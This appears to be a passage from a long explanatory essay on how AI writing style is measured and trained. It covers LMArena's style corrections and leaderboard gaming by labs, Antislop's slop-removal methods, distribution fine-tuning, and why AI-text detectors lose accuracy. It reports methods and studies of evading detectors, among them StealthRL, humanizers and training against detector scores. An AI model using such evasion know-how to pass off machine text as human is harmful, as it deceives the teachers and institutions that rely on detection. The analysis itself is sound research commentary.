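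*Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical note on the simulation, argues that the simulation mixes up luck with real differences between variants. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the random errors have a standard deviation of 5. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10^2 + 5^2}$, or 11.2, and the best of 27 will score about 22 points above average. The real share of this lead is $10^2/(10^2 + 5^2)$, or 80%, so about 18 points are real and the rest is luck. More votes reduce the random errors, whose standard deviation is proportional to one over the square root of the number of votes.

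The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still let companies test several variants, but to limit the effect of luck, scores from votes cast before release are preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that wants a score for an early release must also confirm that the model is identical to the one it will release publicly, which rules out another entry like Meta's.

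New votes do not reduce the other 18 points. LMArena does not see this as a problem, and has called it "a positive thing" when testing helps developers optimise for the preferences of millions of people. That is reasonable if the winning variant gives better answers, but it may have gained those 18 points by using emojis.

Companies can also train their models on data from the contests those models take part in. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere model that differed only in how much of the training data came from LMArena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult LMArena requests, the version with no LMArena data beat a small Llama model 23.5% of the time, the version with 30% did so 42.7% of the time, and the version with 70% did so 49.9% of the time. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the two versions trained on LMArena data did slightly worse than the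 one without it. Arena objected that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result is weak evidence of how people would vote. The result does show that a model can improve at the kind of request found on LMArena without becoming more capable in general.

### Correcting for length and formatting

LMArena knew before Llama 4 that style influenced its votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction that treats style almost as an extra competitor:

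$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\!\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\right)$$

Here *σ* is the same S-shaped function as in preference training, and $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' strengths on a logarithmic scale. Each $z_k$ compares the two answers on one feature of style, and $\gamma_k$ is the weight that voters seem to give it. For length, the comparison starts from

$$\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

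so the difference between 20 and 40 tokens counts for much more than the difference between 500 and 520. The other features are the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. A computer fits all the strengths and weights to the votes at once, and the corrected ranking uses only the strengths.

Length had a weight of .249, and no other feature exceeded .031. If LMSYS scaled the features in the usual way, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival, relative to their combined length, wins about 56% of the time when the models are otherwise equal. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

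Goedecke thinks style matters so much because most people can no longer tell which of two strong models has given the better answer. Someone debugging a program can test the advice, but a visitor comparing two long answers about British India may have little to judge by except presentation.

The correction can still mislead, because longer answers may also be better. An explanation that sets out its reasoning is both longer and more useful, and the correction discounts part of that advantage as an effect of length. LMSYS acknowledged this and hoped to run randomised trials. In *RSI Arena* (2026), a comparison of chat models trained by other AI systems, NVIDIA's own chat model scored 1,134 without a style correction and a model trained by Astra scored 1,041. With the correction they were about level, at 1,054 and 1,061. Yet in a short extra round, voters chose NVIDIA's model in 39 of 65 direct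 contests and the other model in 18. The corrected score estimates what people would choose if the two answers looked alike, but these voters were comparing answers that looked different.

A correction also covers only the features someone thought to measure. When newer models began to sound more emotional, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji counts and sentiment to the features being corrected for. The May 2026 entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes two more biases in a new type of contest, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the company whose model wrote the earlier part of the conversation. A lab that wanted to exploit voters' tastes could look for features not yet corrected for, much as an attacker looks for features that a detector ignores.

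### How a slop score works

By 2025 many readers had tired of the style that these votes reward, and "slop" had become a common word for its stock phrases. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, measure it by comparing how often a model and people use the same pattern *p*:

$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{LLM}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

If a word appears 40 times per million words in a model's stories and 0.5 times per million in human writing, the ratio *ρ* is 80. The patterns with the highest ratios go on a list, and a simple slop score is the number of listed patterns per thousand words.

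Paech and colleagues had each model write 2,000 pieces in response to creative writing prompts from Reddit. They compared the models' word use with a general table of word frequencies, and their two- and three-word phrases with a collection of Reddit stories and Project Gutenberg books. One of Google's Gemma models used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as people did, "shimmered" 2,882 times as often, and the phrase "heart hammered ribs" (with small words removed) 1,192 times as often. In some models, sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" were 6.3 times as common as in human writing. Related models tended to overuse the same patterns, but the patterns differed between model families, so each family needs its own list of them.

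The largest ratios are the least exact because they divide by a tiny number. If the human collection had contained a name twice instead of once, that name's ratio would have halved. Genre also explains part of the difference, since the single-word ratios compare fiction with writing of all kinds, and human novelists use "stammered" more than journalists do. But genre could hardly explain a ratio in the thousands.

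### Training the patterns out

*Antislop* describes two ways of removing the listed patterns. The first leaves the model unchanged and watches the text as the model writes it. When a listed pattern appears, the program goes back to the pattern's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. The new probability is

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \times 10^{-10s}$$

where *s* sets the strength of the ban from 0 to 1. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of .99 and the next best word .0005. With *s* at .2, the first figure drops to .0099. This is still about 20 times the second, so the program lets the word through. When several words would do, the same penalty rules the listed one out. The method can remove every listed pattern, but all the backtracking cuts the speed of writing by 69% with a list of 1,000 patterns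 and by 96% with 8,000.

The second method trains the habit out of the model, using the backtracking program to produce the examples. Each example contains a text up to the point where a listed pattern would begin, the token that would begin it, and several acceptable alternatives. For "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token might be "Elara" and the alternatives "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". Training then works on the raw scores, called logits, that the model converts into probabilities. Each alternative *c* has a weight that depends on its lead over the rejected token, $\Delta_c$, and on a target lead, *m*:

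$$w_c = \min\!\left(1,\ \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{m - \Delta_c}{m}\right)\right)$$

With the default *m* of 2, an alternative that scores below the rejected token gets a weight of 1. One that leads by 1 gets .5, and one that leads by 2, which makes it about seven times as probable, gets 0, so training stops widening the lead. Two other terms penalise changes in the scores, lightly for the tokens in the example and heavily for the rest of the vocabulary. Direct preference optimization, the method that Nicks and colleagues used against detectors, has no such stopping point. Paech and colleagues think this is why it did more damage when they used it on the same examples.

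| Gemma model | Listed patterns removed | Writing quality | Quality of long stories | Vocabulary variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| New method, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| New method, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| Direct preference optimization, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| Direct preference optimization, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

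With 4,000 patterns, the new method removed 90%, the paper's headline figure. It removed 89% from a Mistral model but only 66% from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, whose output became repetitive unless training was limited to its last layer. Scores for mathematics and general knowledge changed little.

The removal figures are reliable because they come from counting. The quality scores, however, come from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and the work of Nicks and colleagues suggests that human readers may disagree with such judges. A low score against a fixed list also does not mean that a model has stopped repeating itself. It may have adopted new repetitions that are not on the list, such as calling every princess Nadia.

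Paech and colleagues aimed to make stories less repetitive and did not train against a detector. They list attempts to evade AI-text detection as a possible harm and leave the effect on detectors to future research.

### Judges of good writing

Labs can use a slop score to find what to remove from a model's writing, but not to learn what good writing looks like. For that, developers can train a reward model on people's judgements of writing quality, and researchers began to build reward models specifically for prose in 2025. The model is trained on pairs of passages to give a higher score to the one that people preferred, usually with the same Bradley–Terry formula that LMArena uses. Developers can then use the score as a reward in training, or have a language model write many drafts and keep the one with the highest score. Picking the top draft has the same problem as testing 27 variants,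 because the winner will often be one that the reward model overrates.

An existing language model can also act as the judge, as Claude 3.7 does for EQ-Bench's creative writing ranking. Samuel Paech, who led *Antislop*, also created EQ-Bench. Surge AI claims that many leading labs have noticed that EQ-Bench often gives worse writing higher scores. In Surge's own analysis, the ranking agreed with expert writers as little as 43% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. One request was for a short story about leaving high school for college in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. The model that ranked second on EQ-Bench at the time used four metaphors in its first five sentences and ended its story years after college. Several human judges unanimously preferred Gemini 3 Flash's story, but the automatic judge strongly preferred the other on originality, coherence and avoidance of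 clichés.

The example is persuasive evidence of one kind of failure, in which an automatic judge rates writing as creative because it contains many literary devices. The 43% figure is weaker evidence, because "as little as" suggests it was the lowest of several results, and in a sample of 100 comparisons a judge that guessed at random would score 43% or less about one time in ten. Surge also sells evaluation by human experts, so it profits if labs distrust automatic judges.

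Surge's alternative, Hemingway-bench, uses more than 5,000 comparisons by professional writers, including screenwriters, poets and copy editors, who did not know which model had written what. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 ranked highest. Surge argues that experts who read slowly catch faults that LMArena's voters miss, such as a character who sits down in a diner booth and later falls off a chair. This is plausible, but professional writers have their own tastes, and a model trained on their votes would learn those tastes too.

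### Matching the whole distribution

In *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning* (May 2026), a developer who writes as Rosmine tries to avoid defining quality by measuring how closely a model's texts as a group resemble human ones. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to predict one human text at a time. Rosmine argues that this misses facts about the whole collection, such as how often texts make the same point or open the same way.

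One of the measures, maximum mean discrepancy, converts each text into a list of numbers representing its content and then compares texts in pairs:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

The human texts are *x* and *x′*, the model's are *y* and *y′*, and *k* is near 1 for similar texts and near 0 for very different ones. Suppose people write half their essays about cats and half about dogs, while a model writes only about cats, and let *k* be 1 for two essays on the same animal and 0 otherwise. The first term is .5, the second is 1, and the average between the groups is .5, so the result is .5 + 1 − 2(.5) = .5. If the model also wrote half its essays about each animal, the result would be 0. The measure can therefore detect that the model covers fewer subjects, even if each of its essays is indistinguishable from a human one.

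Rosmine trained Qwen models on about 185,000 web documents. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the discrepancy was .037 with the best ordinary fine-tuning and .018 with the new method. GPT-5.4-mini chose the new model's text over human text about 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for ordinary fine-tuning. The test conditions favored ordinary fine-tuning, which could use different settings for each measure, while the new method had to use one setting for all of them.

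| Source | Texts with three sentences in a row starting with the same word | Texts with non-English characters |
|---|---|---|
| People | 17.4% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, temperature 0.7 | 53.3% | 1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, temperature 1.0 | 16.3% | 36.5% |
| Distribution Fine Tuning | 18.6% | 8.1% |

Ordinary fine-tuning could match people on the first measure only by inserting stray foreign characters into a third of its texts. The new method cut that share to 8.1%, which is still far above the human figure and would reveal some of its texts as machine-written.

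Rosmine also reports that Pangram rated a sample of 100 outputs as 100% human-written. If all 100 passed independently, the true share that Pangram would catch is probably below 3%. The new method may not be the reason, though. Pangram flags few texts from base models, so fine-tuning on ordinary web pages alone might have removed much of the assistant style. Outsiders can't check because the method is proprietary and Rosmine sells it as a service.

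The stated aim is good writing, and the published measures compare the texts with human prose rather than using a detector's score. Rosmine still presents the Pangram result as a selling point. To discourage spam, the public demo has no API and inserts random fruit or animals into copied text, so "DFT is awesome" might become "otter is awesome".

Making prose less predictable does not make it good. In August 2026 the technology newsletter Every tested a writing model from a new lab that also blamed training for the sameness of AI prose. Its review, *I Tried the AI Model Built to Fix AI Writing* (2026), concluded that the lab had made the writing less predictable, "but not necessarily any better". This is one reviewer's opinion, but raising a model's sampling temperature has much the same effect.

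### What the large labs were aiming for

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2025 that OpenAI and Google had begun to target "ChatGPTese", the recognisable chatbot style. GPT-4o no longer sounded the way it had in November 2024, and GPT-3 had never had the style, so Gwern thought it had persisted mainly because labs neglected the problem. Gwern suggested that OpenAI wanted more personal chatbots, while Google had largely ignored training on human preferences and concentrated on capabilities, so its models' prose may have improved partly as a side effect. The argument relies on changes in the models' output, which don't show what the companies intended.

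Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*, written by someone with long experience of training language models, takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that style competes in training with helpfulness, clarity and honesty, and is harder to measure than any of them. Labs also tune for an average user, which suppresses the quirks that give writing a voice. Above all, no company will give up performance in mathematics or coding for slightly better prose, because better prose would bring in less money. GPT-4.5 wrote somewhat better than its rivals, but OpenAI soon withdrew it because it was slow and expensive. Every also suggests that progress on writing has stalled at the large labs, perhaps because coding is more lucrative.

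There are exceptions. According to Interconnects, the Chinese lab Moonshot AI seems to have taken particular care over the writing of its Kimi K2 models. Interconnects also reports that many of the people preparing a new version of Olmo, an open model, preferred candidates that scored lower on LMArena and a similar test, because the high-scoring style made them cringe. The Daily AI Digest reports that Anthropic's documentation includes instructions for removing Claude's mannerisms, which suggests that training has not removed them and that the company knows some customers dislike them.

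The two views can be reconciled, because a lab can cut the most irritating phrases with little work while spending nearly all its effort on coding. Meta's tuned Llama 4 shows that a lab will also work on style when a public ranking rewards it. This evidence shows companies trying to please readers, voters and customers, and does not concern detectors. There is still no public evidence that a large lab has used a detector's score in training.

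### Why removing the style makes detection harder

A lab that lowers a phrase's slop ratio *ρ* can weaken detectors by accident. Readers learn to recognise a phrase as AI style because it is much more common in machine text than in human text, and a simple detector can use the same difference. If a phrase appears in 30% of machine essays and 1% of human ones, then in a pool with equal numbers of each, an essay containing it is 30 times as likely to be machine-written as human-written. If the lab cuts the machine figure by 90%, to 3%, the phrase is only three times as common in machine essays as in human ones.

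Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a detector flags any essay containing at least one of ten such phrases, and that the phrases occur independently.

| | Machine essays flagged | Human essays flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Before the lab removes 90% of the phrases | 97% | 10% |
| Afterwards | 26% | 10% |

The detector would be just as unfair to people as before and would miss most of the machine essays, even if the lab had made the change only because readers complained and every reader agreed that the essays had improved.

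Real detectors use far more than ten phrases, so the loss will usually be smaller. A model that never says "tapestry" may still order its points in a way typical of models. Removing a habit completely can also create a new sign of machine writing. If 40% of people's essays contain a dash and none of a model's do, the model is 1.7 times as likely as a person to write an essay without one. That is weak evidence, but a trained classifier can combine many such features.

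A drop in detection can't show why a lab changed its model, because training for evasion and training for better prose can remove the same phrases and lower the same scores. The two differ in what the developers rewarded, and only training records or people who worked on the model could establish what that was.

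## Why detectors age even when nobody attacks them

An unchanged detector can lose accuracy even if nobody trains a model against it. Its makers fitted it to text from particular models and people, but new models write differently from old ones, and people's writing habits shift, partly because they now worry about sounding like a machine. Many texts are also written by a person and a model together, and a detector that can only label text "human" or "machine" can't classify these correctly.

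### New models write differently

*A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (Tufts, Zhao and Li, December 2024) tested seven detectors on text from GPT-4o and small versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Phi-3. The detectors' makers had not used any of these models for training or testing. At a false positive rate of 1%, Binoculars caught 58% of the machine texts and Fast-DetectGPT 49%, while none of the other five caught more than 11%. The paper also used datasets that were new to the detectors, some of them not in English, so the new models probably explain only part of these misses. Better models were not clearly harder to catch. The detectors did about equally well on GPT-4o and Mistral, though GPT-4o scored far higher on LMArena (1339 against 1072).

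Researchers can isolate the effect of a new model version only by holding everything else constant. In *EvoBench*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had 29 model versions write counterparts to the same human texts, 150 in each of five genres. The table gives the average AUROC of two detectors on an earlier and a later version from the same family.

| Versions compared | Fast-DetectGPT | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
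| Claude Haiku, March and October 2024 | .91, then .65 | .84, then .82 |
| Claude Sonnet, February and October 2024 | .85, then .76 | .80, then .73 |
| GPT-4o, May and November 2024 | .80, then .73 | .79, then .75 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 and April 2024 | .78, then .77 | .83, then .76 |
| Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) | .80, then .83 | .71, then .73 |

Most of the figures fall, but both Qwen figures rise, and the same new model can lower one detector's score and raise another's. On academic peer reviews, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC dropped from .94 for the older Claude Haiku to .46 for the newer one, slightly worse than guessing, while RADAR's rose from .67 to .82 on the same texts. Yu and colleagues point out that surprisal-based tests depend on how closely the detector's reference model resembles the model that wrote the text, and a new release can suddenly make the two less alike.

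They also propose a single score for how well a detector copes with new versions. It divides the average change in AUROC, *μ*, by the standard deviation of the changes, *σ*, plus 1:

$$\Phi_E = 100 \times \frac{\mu}{\sigma + 1}$$

For Fast-DetectGPT on the GPT-4o family, *μ* is −.037 and *σ* is .027, so the score is −3.6. The standard deviation is supposed to penalise erratic detectors, but it is so small compared with the 1 in the formula that the score is nearly the same as the average change in percentage points. Averaged over all the families, the score was negative for 12 of the 14 detectors.

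The clearest evidence on ageing comes from Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They took 4,000 abstracts that the journal *PNAS* had published before ChatGPT existed, and had 23 model versions rewrite each one. OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba released these versions between June 2023 and August 2026. They then trained detectors on different selections of the rewrites, setting each detector's threshold for a false positive rate of 1%.

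| Training data | Share of rewrites caught |
|---|---|
| The same version as in the test | 99.9% (median) |
| That version and all earlier ones from the same company | 99.3% (median) |
| Only earlier versions from the same company | 85.5% or more for 18 of 20 versions, 26.6% for GPT-5, 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer |
| Only GPT-4 | At most 0.6% for any OpenAI version from GPT-5 onward |
| Only Qwen2.5 | 86% for Qwen3.8 |

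Most new model versions barely affected these detectors, but then one release made them nearly useless. Earlier, *M4* (2023) had found that a detector trained on ChatGPT's answers from March 2023 still worked on its answers from September. So a detector's age in months is a poor guide to whether it still works. A school would need to know which models its students use and whether the detector was trained on text from similar models.

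Nakajima and Mizuno traced the jumps largely to vocabulary. They counted how often each version used each word and compared the counts with a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

*P* and *Q* are the two versions' word frequencies, *M* is their average, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the divergence also used as a drift penalty in preference training. The result is 0 for identical frequencies and 1 for two versions with no words in common. Suppose two models use only two words, and the first word makes up 75% of one model's output and 25% of the other's. *M* is then an even split, and the result is about 0.19.

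Across all 253 pairs of versions, detection was worse when the divergence was larger (rank correlation −.85). The two versions that the older detectors failed on, GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, also differed most in vocabulary from their nearest predecessors. A lab also changes these word counts when it trains out phrases its readers dislike.

Whether a detector worked on another model's text depended more on the model's generation than on the company that made it. A detector trained on GPT-4o's rewrites from November 2024 caught 99.5% of Llama 3.3's, while one trained on GPT-4's caught 0.2% of GPT-5.4's. Detectors trained on newer models also failed on older ones. Those trained on the three GPT-5.6 models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites, so a detector maker who trains only on the latest models will miss text from older ones, which some people still use.

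Training on every version still leaves a trade-off between flagging human abstracts and missing machine-written ones. Nakajima and Mizuno first ran 23 detectors, one for each version, and flagged an abstract if any of them did. If each detector wrongly flagged 1% of human abstracts, independently of the others, together they would flag $1 - 0.99^{23}$, or 21%. Their mistakes overlapped, so the actual figure was 11.9%. A single detector trained on a mixture of all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though it had trained on some of them. Setting the 23 detectors' thresholds jointly eased this trade-off. False flags fell to about the level of the single detector, and the 23 detectors together missed about one in six of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

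Commercial detectors have had the same trouble. Pangram's version 3.3.2 wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts in this study, but it missed most of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites. When Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) tested Pangram on GPT-5.4 after that model's release, in *Hitting a Moving Target*, it labelled only 34% of the outputs as AI-written or AI-assisted, although it was nearly perfect on older models. Pangram has since released newer versions. A vendor can close such a gap by retraining quickly, but until then its detector misses most of what a popular new model writes.

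General-purpose language models may age more slowly than classifiers when people use them as detectors. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026), detectors from the middle of three generations of models were right about 62% of the time on older text and 58% on text from the newest generation. Accuracy was already low and fell only slightly, and the detector's own generation mattered more than the writer's. Recent models are much better at the task. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 gave the same verdict as Pangram 4.1 on 97.6% of 1,000 American news and opinion articles from 10 and 11 November 2026, all newer than the detectors. Pangram's labels served as the answer key, so a mistake that both made would count as correct. In a separate test, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol identified the authors of stories newer than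 their training cutoffs about as well as those of other stories. This is good evidence that some kinds of detector age more slowly than others, though the test used only 200 stories.

### People write differently too

Human writing changes even when no machine is involved. Ren and colleagues took a method that uses word frequencies to estimate how much of a collection is machine-written. They gave it abstracts from 2010 as examples of human writing, then applied it to abstracts posted on the preprint site arXiv in 2020. It attributed 15.1% of the sentences to language models, when the true figure must have been close to zero. Ten years of ordinary change in scientific English was enough to cause the error.

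This kind of ageing is harder to repair. When a new model appears, detector makers can generate as much of its text as they like, but fresh human text is harder to get. Anything that appears online now may have come from a model, and paying people to write under supervision is expensive. Developers therefore rely on text from before 2022, which gets less representative every year. Ren and colleagues suggest adjusting the detector to each new batch of unlabelled texts, since machine texts in a batch tend to resemble one another. This worked well in their experiments but needs a large batch, such as a conference's thousands of submissions rather than a teacher's thirty essays.

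Since ChatGPT's release, people's language has moved both towards that of the models and away from it. *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, cites a finding that "delve" became more than 1,500% more frequent in major scholarly databases between 2022 and 2024. Much of that increase could come from text ChatGPT wrote. But another study cited in the thesis found that words typical of ChatGPT were also becoming roughly 25 to 50% more frequent each year in unscripted conversation, so people seem to have picked them up.

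Some of the words then became less common. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) counted words in the abstracts of all 1.29 million papers posted on arXiv from 2018 to 2024. In March and April 2024, researchers had published lists of words that ChatGPT overuses, including "intricate", "pivotal" and "realm". These words began to appear less often in April, as did "delve". "Significant", which a less widely read paper had singled out, kept rising, and "is" and "are", which ChatGPT tends to avoid, kept declining. Geng and Trotta think that authors kept using ChatGPT but learned to remove the words that might embarrass them.

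Other researchers had attributed the decline to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that the decline began too early for that. This timing argument is weak, because EvoBench includes a GPT-4 version from 9 April 2024. A new model could also have dropped "delve" and kept "significant". Geng and Trotta acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation and that somebody would have to ask the authors to establish the cause. The cause makes little difference for a detector, because a word list drawn up in March 2024 was becoming less useful by the summer either way.

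Some detectors' scores may not reflect such changes. When Geng and Trotta ran Binoculars on samples of real abstracts from 2018 to 2025, its average score stayed flat. But the score also barely moved when GPT-4o-mini revised the abstracts, so its stability here is weak evidence that the detector works well.

Mezeklieva tested whether people could continue to distinguish themselves from a model that keeps copying them. The experiment had 105 native English speakers in 21 chains of five. Each chain began with a news article of about 200 words by GPT-5.2. The first person edited it so that a professor would take it for human writing, explained each edit and passed the result on. The next person saw that version, along with two other articles that GPT-5.2 had revised by imitating the previous person's edits. Each editor after the first was therefore trying to write differently from a model that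 had already copied the previous editor's changes.

A chain would have stopped if two people in a row had said that their edits did not help, but all 21 chains reached the fifth round. Of the 105 editors, 100 thought they had made the text more convincingly human. No reader or detector checked whether they were right, so the experiment shows only that people kept finding edits to try.

Their edits made the vocabulary narrower. Dubois and colleagues' study of sampling measured how many words a text runs before it becomes repetitive, and on that measure the texts' score fell by about 10 words per round. Sentence structure did not change systematically, and the rise in errors was too small to be sure of. Mezeklieva had no comparison group that edited for some other purpose, so part of the narrowing may come from repeated editing of any kind. The narrowing still makes the texts less like the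 output of current models, which have a more varied vocabulary, but a detector trained on older models might count the same edits as signs of a machine.

Telling people that a detector will check their work may also change how they write. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people write short opinion pieces about remote work with access to a Claude chatbot. Twelve first read a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their work. Then 251 judges compared pairs of pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and picked the one they thought a human had written. They chose the warned writer's piece in 54.13% of 1,999 comparisons. Yet the two groups' texts were similar in sentence length, vocabulary, pronouns and contractions, and most writers in both groups had pasted in one of the chatbot's answers almost unchanged.

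Tabach concludes that the judges noticed something these features don't capture. That may be so, but 21 writers are too few to test for differences in the features, so the study could easily have missed a real one. The 54% figure is also uncertain. It drops to about 52% without the two pieces by a warned writer who never used the chatbot. The significance test treats all 1,999 comparisons as independent, although they reuse the same 41 pieces. Judges picked some pieces as human 30% of the time and others 76%, so chance differences between the writers who were warned and those who weren't could plausibly explain the whole gap.

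Students have much more at stake than Tabach's volunteers, who faced no penalty. Jacobs, in *Students are learning to write for AI detectors, not for humans*, describes a checker on a school laptop that rated a student's essay about a Kurt Vonnegut story "18% AI-written". The student changed "devoid" to "without", and the score went to zero. Dadland Maye, a writing instructor, described a student who had always done her own work but began running her drafts through AI tools to see whether they would look suspicious. Another student spent hours rephrasing sentences they had written themselves because a detector had flagged them. These are anecdotes, and nobody has counted how many students do this.

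If many students avoid words that detectors flag, retraining the detector could make things worse for those who don't. Suppose "devoid" appears in 10% of machine essays and 1% of human ones, making it ten times as common in machine essays. If half the students who would have used the word avoid it, the human figure falls to 0.5% and the word becomes twenty times as common in machine essays. A detector trained on the new essays will treat it as stronger evidence of machine writing, and students who still use it will be more likely to be wrongly flagged.

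### Texts by a person and a model

Baumler, Bao and colleagues, in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, studied 81 people as they wrote wedding vows, letters of apology and other pieces where personal style mattered to them. The participants wrote some pieces alone. For others, they listed the details they wanted, a language model wrote a draft, and they edited it until it sounded like them.

As measured by a program that compares writing styles, the edits brought the drafts closer to each person's own writing, but the finished pieces were still closer to machine text than to what the same person wrote alone. The comparison may be a little unfair, since people wrote the unaided pieces for different tasks. The participants rated the edited pieces as just as typical of their style as the ones they had written from scratch, and most said they would like to work this way in future.

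Pangram's scores for the drafts also became more human after the editing, although participants were asked to sound like themselves, not to evade a detector. They switched to British spelling, replaced "assistance" with "help", or added a line from a traditional Church of England eulogy. Ordinary revision can thus make a detector less effective.

Mixed text can also start with a human draft that a model then edits. When Tufts and colleagues asked models to make human-written answers clearer and more professional, the detectors that had previously done best caught noticeably fewer of the results. Asking the models to sound as human as possible made almost no difference. But a detector with the right training can catch edited text of this kind. One caught nearly all the machine text in Nakajima and Mizuno's study, which consisted entirely of human abstracts that a model had rewritten.

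Classifying such a text once a detector has found it is the harder problem. An abstract may report a scientist's own research, argument and results in sentences written by a model. Nakajima and Mizuno count it as AI-generated, but a journal that allows language editing would not. Pangram's middle label, for text that is AI-assisted but not fully AI-generated, describes the abstract better, but the institution still has to decide what it permits. Until it does, nobody can calculate the detector's false positive rate, because that requires knowing which texts count as human.

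### What ageing does to a verdict

Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, 500 of them machine-written, with a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human essays, or 95 of the 9,500. While students use a model the detector was built to recognize, it catches 90% of the machine-written essays, or 450. Then everyone switches to a new model, and the detector catches only 40%, or 200. Nakajima and Mizuno measured a larger drop for GPT-5.

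| | Machine essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar model | 450 | 95 | 17% |
| New model | 200 | 95 | 32% |
| New model, and human writing has drifted too | 200 | 190 | 49% |

In the second row, the detector still wrongly flags the same 95 people, but they now make up 95 of 295 flags instead of 95 of 545, so a flag is almost twice as likely to be wrong. If human writing has also moved away from the detector's examples and the false positive rate has doubled to 2%, as in the third row, nearly half the flags are wrong.

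The share of flags that are wrong also depends on whether the university lets students polish their own drafts with a model. If 1,000 of the 9,500 human essays in the second row are polished drafts, and the detector flags 30% of them, it flags 200 machine essays, 300 polished ones and 85 of the other 8,500. If the university forbids polishing, 85 of the 585 flags are wrong, or 15%. If it allows polishing, 385 are wrong, or 66%.

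The university would see only that the number of flags fell from 545 to 295 when the new model arrived. Because it doesn't know which essays are machine-written, it might reasonably conclude that students were cheating less.

Researchers who use detectors to track machine text over time face the same problem. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) allows for the possibility that the detectors' error rates changed after the calibration period. To keep the calculation manageable, it assumes that each detector's error rates changed once and then stayed constant. That assumption will sometimes be wrong if detectors fail in sudden jumps, as they did with GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer. A drop in the measured share of machine text could then simply mean that a new model the detectors often miss had become popular.

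## 2025 and 2026: retrained detectors and independent tests of them

Most of the detectors that failed in the earlier sections were research tools, tests that need no training, or commercial products from 2023. Detectors that companies keep retraining have done much better. In several recent tests, they wrongly flagged almost no human texts and caught nearly all the text chatbots wrote in answer to a plain request. Attacks that beat research detectors also don't always work on commercial ones. StealthRL got nearly all its texts past Binoculars, but when Xu and colleagues tried the same trained model on GPTZero and Pangram, it could not evade either to a useful degree while preserving the meaning.

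### How Pangram trains its detector

Emi and Spero (2024), in *Pangram Text Technical Report*, describe a training method that works mainly by finding the detector's own false accusations. It has four steps:

1. Collect human texts, and have language models write a counterpart to each one on the same subject.
2. Train a classifier to tell the human texts from their counterparts.
3. Run the classifier on a much larger pool of human texts and pick out the ones it wrongly flags.
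4. Have language models write counterparts to those texts too, add both to the training set, and train again.

Pairing each human text with a machine-written one on the same subject prevents the classifier from using subject to tell them apart. If the human examples were mostly restaurant reviews and the machine examples mostly essays, it could score well just by distinguishing reviews from essays.

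The third step is called hard negative mining, because human texts are the "negatives" and the ones the classifier wrongly flags are the hard ones. Suppose it wrongly flags one human text in 1,000. From a million extra human texts chosen at random, mining would keep the 1,000 it gets wrong and discard the 999,000 it already gets right. If one of the 1,000 is a stiffly worded cover letter, its counterpart will be a machine-written cover letter, so the classifier has to find a difference other than stiffness.

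Mining can only correct mistakes on the kinds of human writing in the pool. When a new model writes in a new way, Pangram has to generate fresh machine text and retrain. It also trains on the output of humanizers, as Masrour and colleagues described in *DAMAGE*.

### Versions and the company's own figures

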